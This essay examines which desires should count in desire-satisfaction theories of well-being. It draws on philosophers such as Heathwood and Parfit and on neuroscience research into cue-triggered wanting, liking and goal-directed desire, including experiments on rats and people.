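# Which kind of desire counts in desire-satisfaction theories of well-being

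## Desire-satisfaction theories and the question of which desires count

According to desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Philosophers treat these theories as one of the leading accounts of well-being, and many economists have taken some version of them for granted since the middle of the twentieth century. People want things in very different ways. A person can want to finish a degree and also feel a sudden pull toward a plate of biscuits that she had not thought about a minute earlier. A desire theorist has to decide whether getting the biscuits is good for her in the same way that getting the degree is.

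Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Being good for someone is only one kind of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a donation to charity may be morally good, and good for its recipients, whether or not it is good for the donor. A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for someone in itself, apart from what it leads to. Hedonists say this is pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective list theorists name things such as knowledge and friendship, which on many versions benefit people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, whatever that is.

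### Why people find the theory attractive

The best-known argument for desire-satisfaction theories comes from Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must be connected to what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. He thought any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood puts the intuition more plainly in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, writing that it is hard to believe we can benefit a woman by giving her things that leave her cold and always will. Wanting something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive, so Railton's requirement seems to lead toward a theory based on desire.

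Railton's requirement is only a necessary condition. If it is correct, nothing can be good for people that fails to engage them, but it does not follow that everything they feel moved to pursue is good for them. His wording also covers both what is compelling and what is attractive, and a ringing telephone can be compelling without being at all attractive. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes the requirement to be about attraction, and argues that it therefore supports a theory based on what genuinely appeals to people over one based on whatever they are disposed to do. Some philosophers doubt that the requirement favors desire theories at all. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow for people who are alienated from their own well-being, and that sophisticated objectivists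 can use a requirement of this kind against their opponents.

Economists came to the theory in a different way. A. C. Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, believed in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly through money, by way of people's desires and aversions. Later economists kept his method but dropped his belief, and came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare itself rather than a sign of it. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This view has a practical attraction because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, whereas an economist can observe what people choose, rank the options accordingly and attach prices to the ranking.

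Heathwood objects that making welfare easier to measure does not make a theory more likely to be true. An economist who infers desires from choices also assumes a very broad notion of desire, which includes anything that moves a person to act, because a choice most directly shows that something disposed the person to make it.

### The theory as a sum

The simplest version is precise enough to write down. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets it out as three claims: each satisfied desire is good for the person and each frustrated one is bad; how good or bad depends on the intensity of the desire; and the well-being in a life, or in any stretch of it, is the total. In symbols:

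W = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ

Here each s is the strength of one desire, and the v beside it is +1 if the person gets what she wants and −1 if she does not. Someone with a satisfied desire of strength 4 and a frustrated one of strength 3 has a total of 4 − 3 = +1.

A desire's satisfaction condition is what must be the case for the desire to be satisfied. On the standard view, the person need not feel satisfied or even know that the condition is met. In Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, a woman connected to an "experience machine" could have every experience of writing a great novel without writing anything. If she wanted to write a great novel, and not merely to have the experience, her desire remains frustrated however pleased she feels. Many people count this in the theory's favor because they think she is missing something.

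Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. The simple desire-satisfaction theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Heathwood defends the simple theory against most other objections but thinks it is probably false because of cases like this one. The theory could require that a person be aware of getting what she wants, but it would then imply that a spouse's undiscovered affair does her no harm, and many people believe that it does.

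The strength of a desire is how much a person wants something. It can be measured by choice, so that the stronger of two desires is the one the person would act on if she could act on only one, or by how much the prospect appeals to her. The two measures can give different results, as when someone grits her teeth and visits a gloomy acquaintance while longing to go for a walk. Heathwood observes that the choice measure encourages the idea that desires can only be ranked. That would be a problem for the formula, because ranks cannot be added. If we know only that a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we cannot tell whether his preference for tea over coffee is stronger than his preference for coffee over water. The sum needs numbers that measure how strong each desire is, and the simple theory assumes that such numbers exist.

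It is also an assumption that frustrated desires reduce well-being. In later work on ill-being (what makes a life go badly), Heathwood calls this the Frustration View and describes it as the received approach. On this view, if satisfying desires is a basic good, then frustrating them is the one corresponding basic bad.

Most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. They exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means to something else. Suppose a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there, but it snows after she has had to cancel her trip. The snow does her no good, and excluding instrumental desires can explain why. Heathwood, however, cites a case that gives reason to doubt whether this restriction is viable. A father may long to see top marks on his son's report card only because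 of what they lead to, yet it seems good for him when his son gets them.

A desire-satisfaction theory must also specify which desires to add up. Parfit described an offer to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and would have an ample supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without one soon becomes very painful. If well-being is the sum of particular satisfactions and frustrations, accepting the offer makes the person better off, because every morning brings another large satisfaction. Parfit thought few people would accept. He suggested consulting global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. Most of us would prefer a life without the addiction.

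Global desires also have weaknesses. Many people rarely form any, and animals presumably never do. Global desires can also rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a monk, raised in the monastery from early childhood, who is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener and prefers to stay because he has no conception of either life. Cases like this have led some philosophers to count idealized desires instead, the ones a person would have if fully informed.

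Heathwood has a different reply to the problem of ill-informed desires. Suppose a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted, and falls ill. According to Heathwood, quenching his thirst was good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the illness frustrated many of his other desires. The simple theory implies both, so a critic needs a case in which satisfying a desire seems worthless, or nearly so, even when nothing bad comes of it.

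### Three processes and one evening

Neuroscience gives some reason to look for such cases among ordinary wants. Neuroscientists distinguish at least three processes that can lead a person to the same act. Cue-triggered wanting, also called incentive salience, is a pull toward a reward, usually set off by a sight or sound associated with it. Neuroscientists often write it as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. A goal-directed desire is for an outcome that the person represents and values, and it guides action through beliefs about how to bring that outcome about. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the person has often repeated it there, whatever the outcome is now worth to them.

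An invented example combines all three in one evening. Ana has three hours free and wants to spend them reading a novel for its own sake. This desire has strength 6. A badge lights up on her phone and sets off an urge to open a social media feed. The urge has strength 9 and lasts five minutes, whether or not she gives in to it. Ana also habitually unlocks her phone whenever she sits on the sofa, without noticing. Suppose that if she opens the feed, she will not get back to the novel that night, but nothing else important depends on whether she opens it. She will have no regrets in the morning, and no important message is waiting.

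Now take a theorist who counts every motivating state at its momentary strength. Leaving the habit aside for the moment, the sums are short.

| What Ana does | Desire to read (6) | Urge to open the feed (9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps reading | +6 | −9 | −3 |
| Opens the feed | −6 | +9 | +3 |

Opening the feed is better for Ana by six points. Dropping the Frustration View doesn't change the order, since 9 is still more than 6. The theorist also can't appeal to later frustrations, as in the polluted river case, because the example has none other than the lost evening of reading, which is already in the table.

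An example from Heathwood gives that answer some support. A man wants a vacuum-powered haircutting device only because he has sat up late watching infomercials. Heathwood concludes that if the man gets the device and is glad to have it, he is better off, and that it is paternalistic to deny this because of where the desire came from. By the same reasoning, we can't discount Ana's urge just because a company designed the badge to attract her attention. But the man is glad when the device arrives. The description of Ana's evening specifies only how strong her urge is. It doesn't imply that she would be glad of the feed or that she finds the prospect of it appealing.

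This result is partly an artifact of ignoring time. Heathwood's own version requires concurrence, meaning the person must still want the thing while she is getting it, and it gives weight to how long the wanting and the getting last together. If we multiply strength by minutes, the evening of reading is worth 6 × 180, or 1,080, and the urge at most 9 × 5, or 45, so reading is now much better for Ana. But suppose the badge lights up again every seven minutes or so and sets off the same urge each time. Twenty-four urges equal the evening of reading, and with the twenty-fifth it becomes better for her to spend the evening answering her phone. Whoever controls the badge could then make the feed better for her simply by lighting it more often. Weighting by time therefore doesn't prevent a smaller version of Parfit's drug case.

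Counting only global desires would exclude the urge. It would also exclude her desire to read, which concerns a single evening rather than the shape of her life.

Ana's habit raises a different problem. It has no number in the example because it is unclear whether it has a strength in the sense the formula uses. If a desire is any state that disposes a person to bring something about, then the habit may well qualify, and an unlocked phone that she neither noticed nor cared about adds a little to her well-being. Few people will want to accept that. But a theorist who excludes the habit needs a reason, and that reason may also apply to the urge.

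Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, divides desire theories into unrestricted ones, which count all of a person's desires, and restricted ones, which count only some. Heathwood lists proposals to count only idealized desires, desires about oneself, desires that one wants to have or autonomous desires, among others. He rejects them all in favor of a distinction between being attracted to something and merely being disposed to pursue it. Whether that distinction, or any of the others, distinguishes Ana's novel from her feed depends partly on what kind of state her urge is.

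## How the brain produces cue-triggered wanting

Ana wasn't thinking about the feed until the badge lit up on her phone. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have studied cue-triggered urges like this since the 1980s, mainly in rats and mainly to explain addiction. On their theory, the strength of the urge depends on what the brain has learned about the cue and on the brain's state when the cue appears.

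The learning is Pavlovian, like that of the dogs that came to salivate at the sound of a bell. A cue with no value of its own, such as a tone or a light, comes just before a reward often enough for the brain to link the two. When the cue appears again, the brain combines this link with its present state, which depends on hunger, stress, excitement, drugs and much else, and produces a short burst of motivation. This happens largely in the mesolimbic dopamine system, in which neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens and other structures deep in the forebrain. According to *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016), the cue itself becomes attractive, grabs attention and triggers an urge to obtain and consume the reward.

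A bodily need motivates little without a cue. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues, 2022) cites early experiments in which signals of food motivated eating but signals of hunger did not. Later researchers added that hunger can multiply the effect of a food signal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) calls these the Bindra-Toates rules, after the two psychologists who proposed them.

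### A formula for the pull of a cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into a formula. Let r be the learned value of the reward that a cue announces, and V the learned value of whatever usually comes after that. A number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts V because it is further off. A standard learning model gives the cue a value of r + γV. Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (kappa) for the physiological state at the moment of meeting the cue, and it enters in one of two ways:

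Multiplicative version: pull = κr + γV

Additive version: pull = (r + log κ) + γV

If the state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and both versions give the learned value. An appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it toward 0. The table, which uses natural logarithms, shows the case where nothing of value follows the reward, so V is zero.

| Learned value r | State factor κ | Multiplicative pull | Additive pull |
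|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.39 |
| −2 | 4 | −8 | −0.61 |
| −2 | 20 | −40 | 1.00 |

In the multiplicative version, a cue with a learned value of 2 has a pull of 2 when κ is 1 and a pull of 8 when κ is 4, even though the animal has learned nothing new. But multiplying by a positive number can't make a repulsive cue attractive, and a higher κ only makes it more repulsive. The additive version can make a repulsive cue attractive if κ is large enough (above about 7.4 for a learned value of −2). A negative κ in the multiplicative version would also change the sign, but it would reverse the ranking. If three salt solutions have learned values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting one the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the best of several bad options usually stays the best when they all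 improve.

The formula also implies that a change of state most affects cues that come immediately before a reward. Suppose one tone is followed by a second tone and then by sugar worth 2, and γ is 0.9. The first tone has no immediate reward for κ to multiply, so its pull is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in any state. The pull of the second tone is 2κ, which is 8 when κ is 4. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment of this design. They recorded from the ventral pallidum, which relays signals from the nucleus accumbens, and found that amphetamine selectively increased its response to the second cue. This happened whether the rats had amphetamine in their blood at the time or had received repeated doses a month earlier.

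Zhang and colleagues infer a rise in κ from the change in behavior or neural firing that κ is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it independently. They choose between the two versions of the formula according to whether the cue's value changes sign. The formula therefore describes how learning and bodily state combine, but it can't yet predict how strong a given person's urge will be.

Even so, it raises a problem for a theory that weights desires by their strength. Ana's urge had strength 9 and her desire to read had strength 6. Suppose the badge has a learned value of 3 and a stressful day has raised κ to 3. On a calm day, the same badge would produce an urge of strength 3, and on the simple sum she would do better to keep reading. The feed is the same on both days, and she need not expect to enjoy it more on the stressful one. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, an increase in κ raises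 decision utility (how much a thing moves someone to choose it) but need not change predicted utility (how good they expect it to be) or experienced utility (how good it turns out to be).

A desire theorist can answer that ordinary desires depend on bodily state too. A thirsty woman wants water more than she did an hour ago, and water also does her more good than it would have done then. Dependence on bodily state is therefore an objection only if a cue's pull can increase when the benefit does not.

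### Wanting without liking

Psychologists measure how strongly a cue affects reward-seeking with a procedure called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. *Diet and obesity effects on cue-driven food-seeking* describes a human version that uses a picture of a vending machine. Participants learn that colored lights predict particular snacks and, separately, that pressing one button gets them M&M's and another gets them chips. In the test, the lights come on while participants can press either button. Pressing has never affected the lights, so if people press more when a light comes on, the light must have increased their motivation or changed what they were thinking of.

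In 2000 Berridge's laboratory used this procedure to find out what dopamine contributes. The experimenters taught rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. They also showed the rats a thirty-second light followed by three free pellets, fifty times. Then they injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine signaling, into the nucleus accumbens and let the rats press while the light came on at intervals. No pellets arrived and pressing did not turn on the light, so the rats could not have learned during the test to press more. While the light was on, amphetamine increased pressing on the sugar lever by up to 400 percent. When the light went off, the rate fell back to about what it was without the drug. The light had no comparable effect on rats that had seen it at times unrelated to the pellets.

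The researchers judged liking from the rats' faces and paws. Rats rhythmically stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes, and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants lick their lips or grimace. In a second group of eleven rats, the same doses of amphetamine did not increase the positive reactions to a bittersweet solution, and if anything slightly reduced them. The comparison with the first group isn't perfect, since both the rats and the food were different. But morphine given near the same spot does increase positive reactions, so the measure can detect an increase in liking.

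Removing dopamine reduces wanting and again leaves liking unchanged. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they showed normal signs of liking a sweet solution when experimenters put it in their mouths, and they could learn to dislike it. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce reported wanting for a reward but not reported liking. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

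Intense pleasure seems to depend on much smaller areas, which respond to the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals. Berridge and Robinson estimate that the area in a rat's nucleus accumbens takes up a cubic millimeter, or a tenth of the structure. Stimulating the other nine tenths can make a rat want food intensely, but does not make it like the food more. A brain-imaging study of people, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), found a pattern consistent with this. Activity in the nucleus accumbens dominated while participants expected juice, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex dominated after they received it.

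An increase in wanting does not guarantee an increase in liking, or vice versa, so a strong urge is not in itself evidence that its target will bring pleasure. This does not mean that wanting and liking usually diverge.

### Attraction to salt and to shocks

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used salt to test whether people and animals want only what they remember enjoying. (Mike Robinson is a different psychologist from Terry.) They trained twelve rats with a lever that appeared just before a solution three times saltier than seawater ran into their mouths. The rats hated the solution and learned to turn away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever appeared before sugar, and a third was followed by nothing.

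One night, after at least fifty pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic a lack of sodium, a state new to them. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the solution at that concentration again. The additive version of the formula is meant to handle the change from a negative value to a positive one. A learned value of −2 and a κ of 20 would give a pull of 1.

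The experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure but not from present liking. Most of the rats began to make the facial movements of enjoyment toward the end of the lever's appearance, and when the salt came, the rats liked it. Because they needed sodium, the cue-triggered urge was, if anything, a better guide to their good than their memories were. In earlier experiments, rats lacking sodium failed to perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it in that state.

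It is also less clear that dopamine is responsible here. Robinson and Berridge found raised activity in the dopamine system when rats lacking sodium encountered the lever, but they did not block dopamine to test whether the attraction would disappear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. Researchers also disagree about dopamine's role in opioid addiction. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that their theory covers opioid addiction, but acknowledge that other researchers think opioid use doesn't require the mesolimbic dopamine system.

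Another experiment comes closer to showing wanting with no benefit at all. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked anything that touched it. In sixteen of the rats, laser light could make neurons fire in the central amygdala, a region that works closely with the dopamine system. The laser came on whenever one of these rats went within two centimeters of the rod. Six control rats also received the laser, but it could not make their neurons fire.

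The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. The others kept going back, taking an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They sniffed the rod and chewed it. When the experimenters hid the rod behind a block, all five rats in that test climbed over the block, about five times each in fifteen minutes. Rats that had been drawn to the rod would also work to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

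The rats seem to have been attracted to the rod itself and not just the laser, because the same stimulation did not attract them to a wooden block, or to a similar-looking rod that gave no shock. The shock apparently still hurt, since the rats flinched as much as the control animals did, though flinching is a reflex and may not reveal how bad the shock felt. When the laser stayed off for a day, most of the rats approached the rod less than half as often, so they had not simply learned to regard it as good. A follow-up, *Wanting what hurts* (2025), found that stimulating only the central amygdala neurons that have D1 dopamine receptors is enough to produce the attraction.

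The experiment used a laser to activate the amygdala, which doesn't happen to people in everyday life, and it doesn't show how often anyone wants something that only hurts. It does show that the brain can drive pursuit without an apparent prospect of pleasure or relief. We therefore can't infer from the strength of Ana's urge that she would be glad of the feed, since an urge can be strong enough to make an animal climb a wall to reach something that isn't pleasant.

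### Cues after a full meal

The evidence from people is less dramatic. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating*, participants ate their fill of a very tasty food and then pressed keys for that food or a plainer one. With no cue, they pressed 5.85 times per trial for the food they had just eaten and 8.29 times for the other. But a cue for the tasty food raised that food's share of the presses, compared with a cue that predicted nothing. The effect was no larger in people who binged than in people who didn't. Bosulu and colleagues mention similar findings for M&M's and, in smokers, for pictures of cigarettes.

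Experiments with rats suggest that satiety removes one effect of a food cue but not another, so this may not be a simple case of a cue overriding satiety. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, distinguished a general effect, in which the cue makes a rat work harder for food of any kind, from a specific effect, in which it steers the rat toward the particular food it signals. Letting the rats eat their fill abolished the general effect and left the specific effect intact. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, likewise found that satiety sharply reduced lever pressing overall but did not weaken the specific effect.

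If satiety lowers κ, the formula implies that a cue's general effect and its steering effect should both weaken after a meal, but only the general effect does. Perhaps the cue steers people partly by reminding them of a particular snack and the key that earns it. If so, the binge-eating study, which measured steering, is good evidence that cues can move people toward food they have had enough of, but weaker evidence that cues do this through incentive salience.

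### What this means for counting desires

Cue-triggered wanting is brief and depends heavily on the situation, and both features bear on whether it belongs in a theory of well-being. The surges that Berridge and Robinson describe in addiction last seconds or minutes, although a new cue can start another. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they can't smoke, but start to as landing approaches. Ana could probably have got rid of her urge by putting the phone in a drawer, but she would still have wanted to read the novel if she had put that away.

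Cue-triggered wanting can also go against what a person expects to enjoy and what she thinks best. Berridge and Robinson give the example of a recovering addict who sincerely wants to abstain but relapses on encountering a drug cue. On their theory, repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to such cues for years, as if κ could rise sharply at any time, even if the person no longer expects much pleasure from the drug.

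Sometimes people don't notice the wanting at all. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and believed they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge describes a milder case in which thirsty people saw smiling or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. Those who saw smiling faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, and angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither group reported any change in mood. A theory that counts every motivating state as a desire implies that the cocaine users were getting something they wanted when they pressed the cocaine button, though they would have denied wanting it.

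These cases are unusual. Berridge and Robinson stress that cue-triggered wanting and ordinary desire generally occur together, and that cue-triggered wanting makes ordinary desire feel more urgent. A hungry man who wants dinner wants it more when he smells it cooking. Because the two occur together, it is hard to leave cue-triggered wanting out of the sum. If we measure the strength of Ana's desire to read by what she would choose, the 6 may include some extra pull from the sight of the book on the table. A theorist who wants to exclude cue-triggered wanting has to subtract its effect from desires she means to keep, and nobody knows how to do this for a person in everyday life.

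### Rolls's objection

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist in Oxford, doubts that the division between wanting and liking is as deep as Berridge and Robinson think. On his theory, genes specify perhaps a hundred basic rewards, such as a sweet taste or a pleasant touch. Rolls (2023) argues in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that the same specification accounts for both working to get a reward and the emotional state on getting it. Liking sugar would be of little use to an animal that never looked for it, and Rolls thinks a single specification for both is a very efficient product of evolution.

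Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, reserves the word "motivation" for states in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates. A bell can make a dog salivate without any such state, because the sound can trigger the response directly. He thinks "wanting" names something more limited than motivation, namely conditioned approach to rewards.

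The first argument does not rule out a dissociation between wanting and liking. Even if the genes specify sweetness as a reward only once, the brain may use separate machinery to pursue it and to enjoy it, so damage or drugs may affect one and not the other. The rats without dopamine, for example, enjoyed sugar but never went to get it. Berridge and Robinson can also accept that wanting and liking normally go together, which is all that Rolls's point about evolution requires.

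Cues also do more than draw animals toward them. In one version of the amphetamine experiment, the cue was a sound from a wall speaker away from the lever, and the rats still pressed the sugar lever more when they heard it. The rats that climbed a barrier to reach the shock rod were also doing more than moving toward something in front of them.

Rolls's objection to the word "wanting" is stronger. He holds that an animal is motivated by a goal only if it would stop acting once the goal lost its value. A cue can keep a rat pressing for food it has just eaten its fill of, so the rat fails this test. Berridge and Robinson agree that ordinary wanting is different from the cue-triggered kind, because it involves a goal that a person could state. Evidence that the brain "wants" sugar therefore doesn't show that neuroscientists have discovered a desire, still less one whose satisfaction is good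 for someone.

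## How goal-directed desire works and how it is tested

Animals can't say what they are trying to get, so psychologists have to infer their goals from behavior. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine count an action as goal-directed only if it meets two criteria. Under the belief criterion, the animal must act because it has learned that the action brings about a particular outcome. Under the desire criterion, it must act because of the value it currently places on that outcome. *Actions and Habits* describes the belief and the desire as combining in a practical inference: I want sugar, pressing the lever gets me sugar, so I press the lever.

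A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

pull of an action = p × u

Here p is how likely the animal thinks the action is to produce the outcome, and u is the value it places on the outcome. If sugar is worth 4 and the animal expects a press to produce it half the time, the pull of pressing is 2. If the animal goes off sugar and u drops to 1, the pull drops to 0.5. If it learns that pressing no longer works, the pull drops to zero, even if sugar is still worth 4.

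A desire-satisfaction theory should measure the strength of a desire by u, how much the person wants the outcome, and not by the pull toward acting, which also depends on whether the person expects action to bring the outcome about. A woman with an incurable illness may want a cure more than anything and do nothing to get one, because she knows nothing she does would help. A theorist who measures desires by what people do therefore has to allow for what they believe.

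### Making sugar unwanted

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson first reported in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how it worked. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. A control group got the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several rounds, the first group was eating fewer pellets than the control group. When all the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any pellets, the first group pressed less than the control group.

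The final test had to be run without pellets. If each press had produced a nasty pellet, the rats could have learned from this to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that the pellets are now bad.

In a related experiment that Dickinson described in 1985, the rats pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, explain this by supposing that a goal-directed process and a habitual one both influenced the action. On this view, the test shows how much a goal controls an action, rather than sorting actions into goal-directed and habitual ones.

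Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty adapted the test for people in 2007. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), participants learned that two actions led to two different foods, then ate one of the foods until they would take no more. When they chose between the actions again, with neither food provided, they chose the action for that food less often. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, was also lower for that action than for the other.

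Later experiments of the same type show the procedure in more detail. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014), participants chose between abstract pictures on a screen and received drinks through tubes held between their lips. One picture in a pair produced chocolate milk or tomato juice half the time and fruit tea a quarter of the time, and the other never produced milk or juice. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors* (2023), participants had to eat oranges or chocolate pudding for at least five minutes, until they were really full. On average they ate three or four oranges, or about two cups of pudding. They then completed 75 trials of each of three types, without receiving any chocolate milk or orange juice. On the trials that had previously produced these drinks, both pictures now produced mint tea one time in five, so the tea gave participants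 no reason to prefer either picture.

Using two foods also helps to test the belief criterion. If there were only one, being in the laboratory might remind people of a food they were sick of and make them less willing to do anything there. That general reluctance would not explain why people tested with two foods avoid one action and keep choosing the other. To choose selectively, they must have learned which action produces which food.

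### Hungry rats that don't press more

Balleine found in 1992 that rats that had learned to press a lever for a new food while well fed did not press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed the reverse in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats trained while hungry do not press noticeably less when they are less hungry, unless they have eaten the pellets in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, in which an animal finds out how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

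Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, showed the same for thirst. Twenty-eight rats with plenty of water learned to press a lever for a flavored drink. Half had previously had the drink after 22.5 hours without water, and the other half had only had it when they weren't thirsty. The experimenters then made half of each group thirsty and let all the rats press the lever for twenty minutes without giving them the drink. The seven thirsty rats that had previously had the drink while thirsty pressed more than any other group. The other seven thirsty rats pressed no more than the rats with plenty of water.

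When pressing earned the drink again, the difference between the two thirsty groups was no longer significant. The inexperienced rats had apparently been ready to value the drink, but they had to taste it before that readiness affected how much they pressed. In another experiment, thirsty rats chose between two levers that had earned different drinks, and they favored the lever for the drink they had previously had while thirsty. A general increase in arousal would not explain that preference.

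Cue-triggered wanting changes much faster. In the salt experiment, rats lacking sodium for the first time approached the salt lever at once, before they had tasted salt in that state. Dickinson and Balleine set out the contrast in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994). A cue's motivating effect depends on whether its outcome is relevant to the animal's present state, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. The value of a goal, by contrast, has to be learned. In the two formulas, a change in the body immediately changes κ, and so the pull of a cue, but u stays the same until the animal tries the outcome.

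This suggests that cue-triggered wanting and goal-directed desire are different states rather than stronger and weaker forms of one state. They draw on different information, so an animal can place two different values on the same food at once.

### A lever and then a chain

Balleine and Dickinson also found that when they paired sugar with illness only once, rats kept pressing a lever for sugar until they tasted it again after the illness. Robert Rescorla, however, found in the 1990s that a single pairing reduced lever pressing and chain pulling without any further tasting.

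Balleine and colleagues thought the equipment might explain the disagreement. In their chambers, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the press was closer to the reward. To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order. Half had to press first and half had to pull first. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, eight rats received the lithium injection immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

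The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. These rats performed the first action less often than the rest, but the second just as often. Balleine and colleagues concluded that a cue-based process influences the action closest to the reward, while the value the animal has learned from experience controls the earlier action.

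If people work in the same way, a man who fell ill after eating mussels for the first time might happily book a table at the same restaurant to eat them again, then recoil when they arrive. When he booked, he would still have been relying on the value he gave mussels before he fell ill.

The experiment also complicates the devaluation test, which relies on Rolls's criterion that an animal motivated by a goal would stop once the goal lost its value. The second action declined at once, apparently without the kind of learning that changes a goal's value. A decline after devaluation therefore doesn't prove that an action was goal-directed, though continued action can still count against that explanation.

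It is unclear how far incentive learning limits human desires, because people can also learn by being told. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants earned gold and silver coins for separate virtual piggy banks. The experimenters devalued one kind of coin just by telling participants that its piggy bank was full. But coins are useful only for what they can be exchanged for, so a fact about the exchange is enough to change their value. It may be harder to learn from someone else how good a drink will taste when you are thirsty.

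### Desires that depend on reasons

Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, describe a human desire that changes without the person trying what she wants. A company you like announces a new device, and the publicity makes you want it. Then reviewers all call it clunky and badly engineered. Your desire disappears, and you don't have to resist it. Dill and Holton call this a cognitive desire, meaning one that a person has for reasons and that fades as she loses confidence in those reasons.

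Dill and Holton contrast goal-directed desires with what they call incentive salience desires, which can outlast any belief that their object is worth having. Many people have wanted another chocolate while knowing that they wouldn't enjoy it and might feel sick. On Dill and Holton's account, dopamine helps form a lasting disposition to want a food and later triggers the urge for it. The disposition weakens only gradually if the food stops being pleasant. As long as the food stays pleasant, the disposition gets stronger, even if the person comes to believe that the food is harming her.

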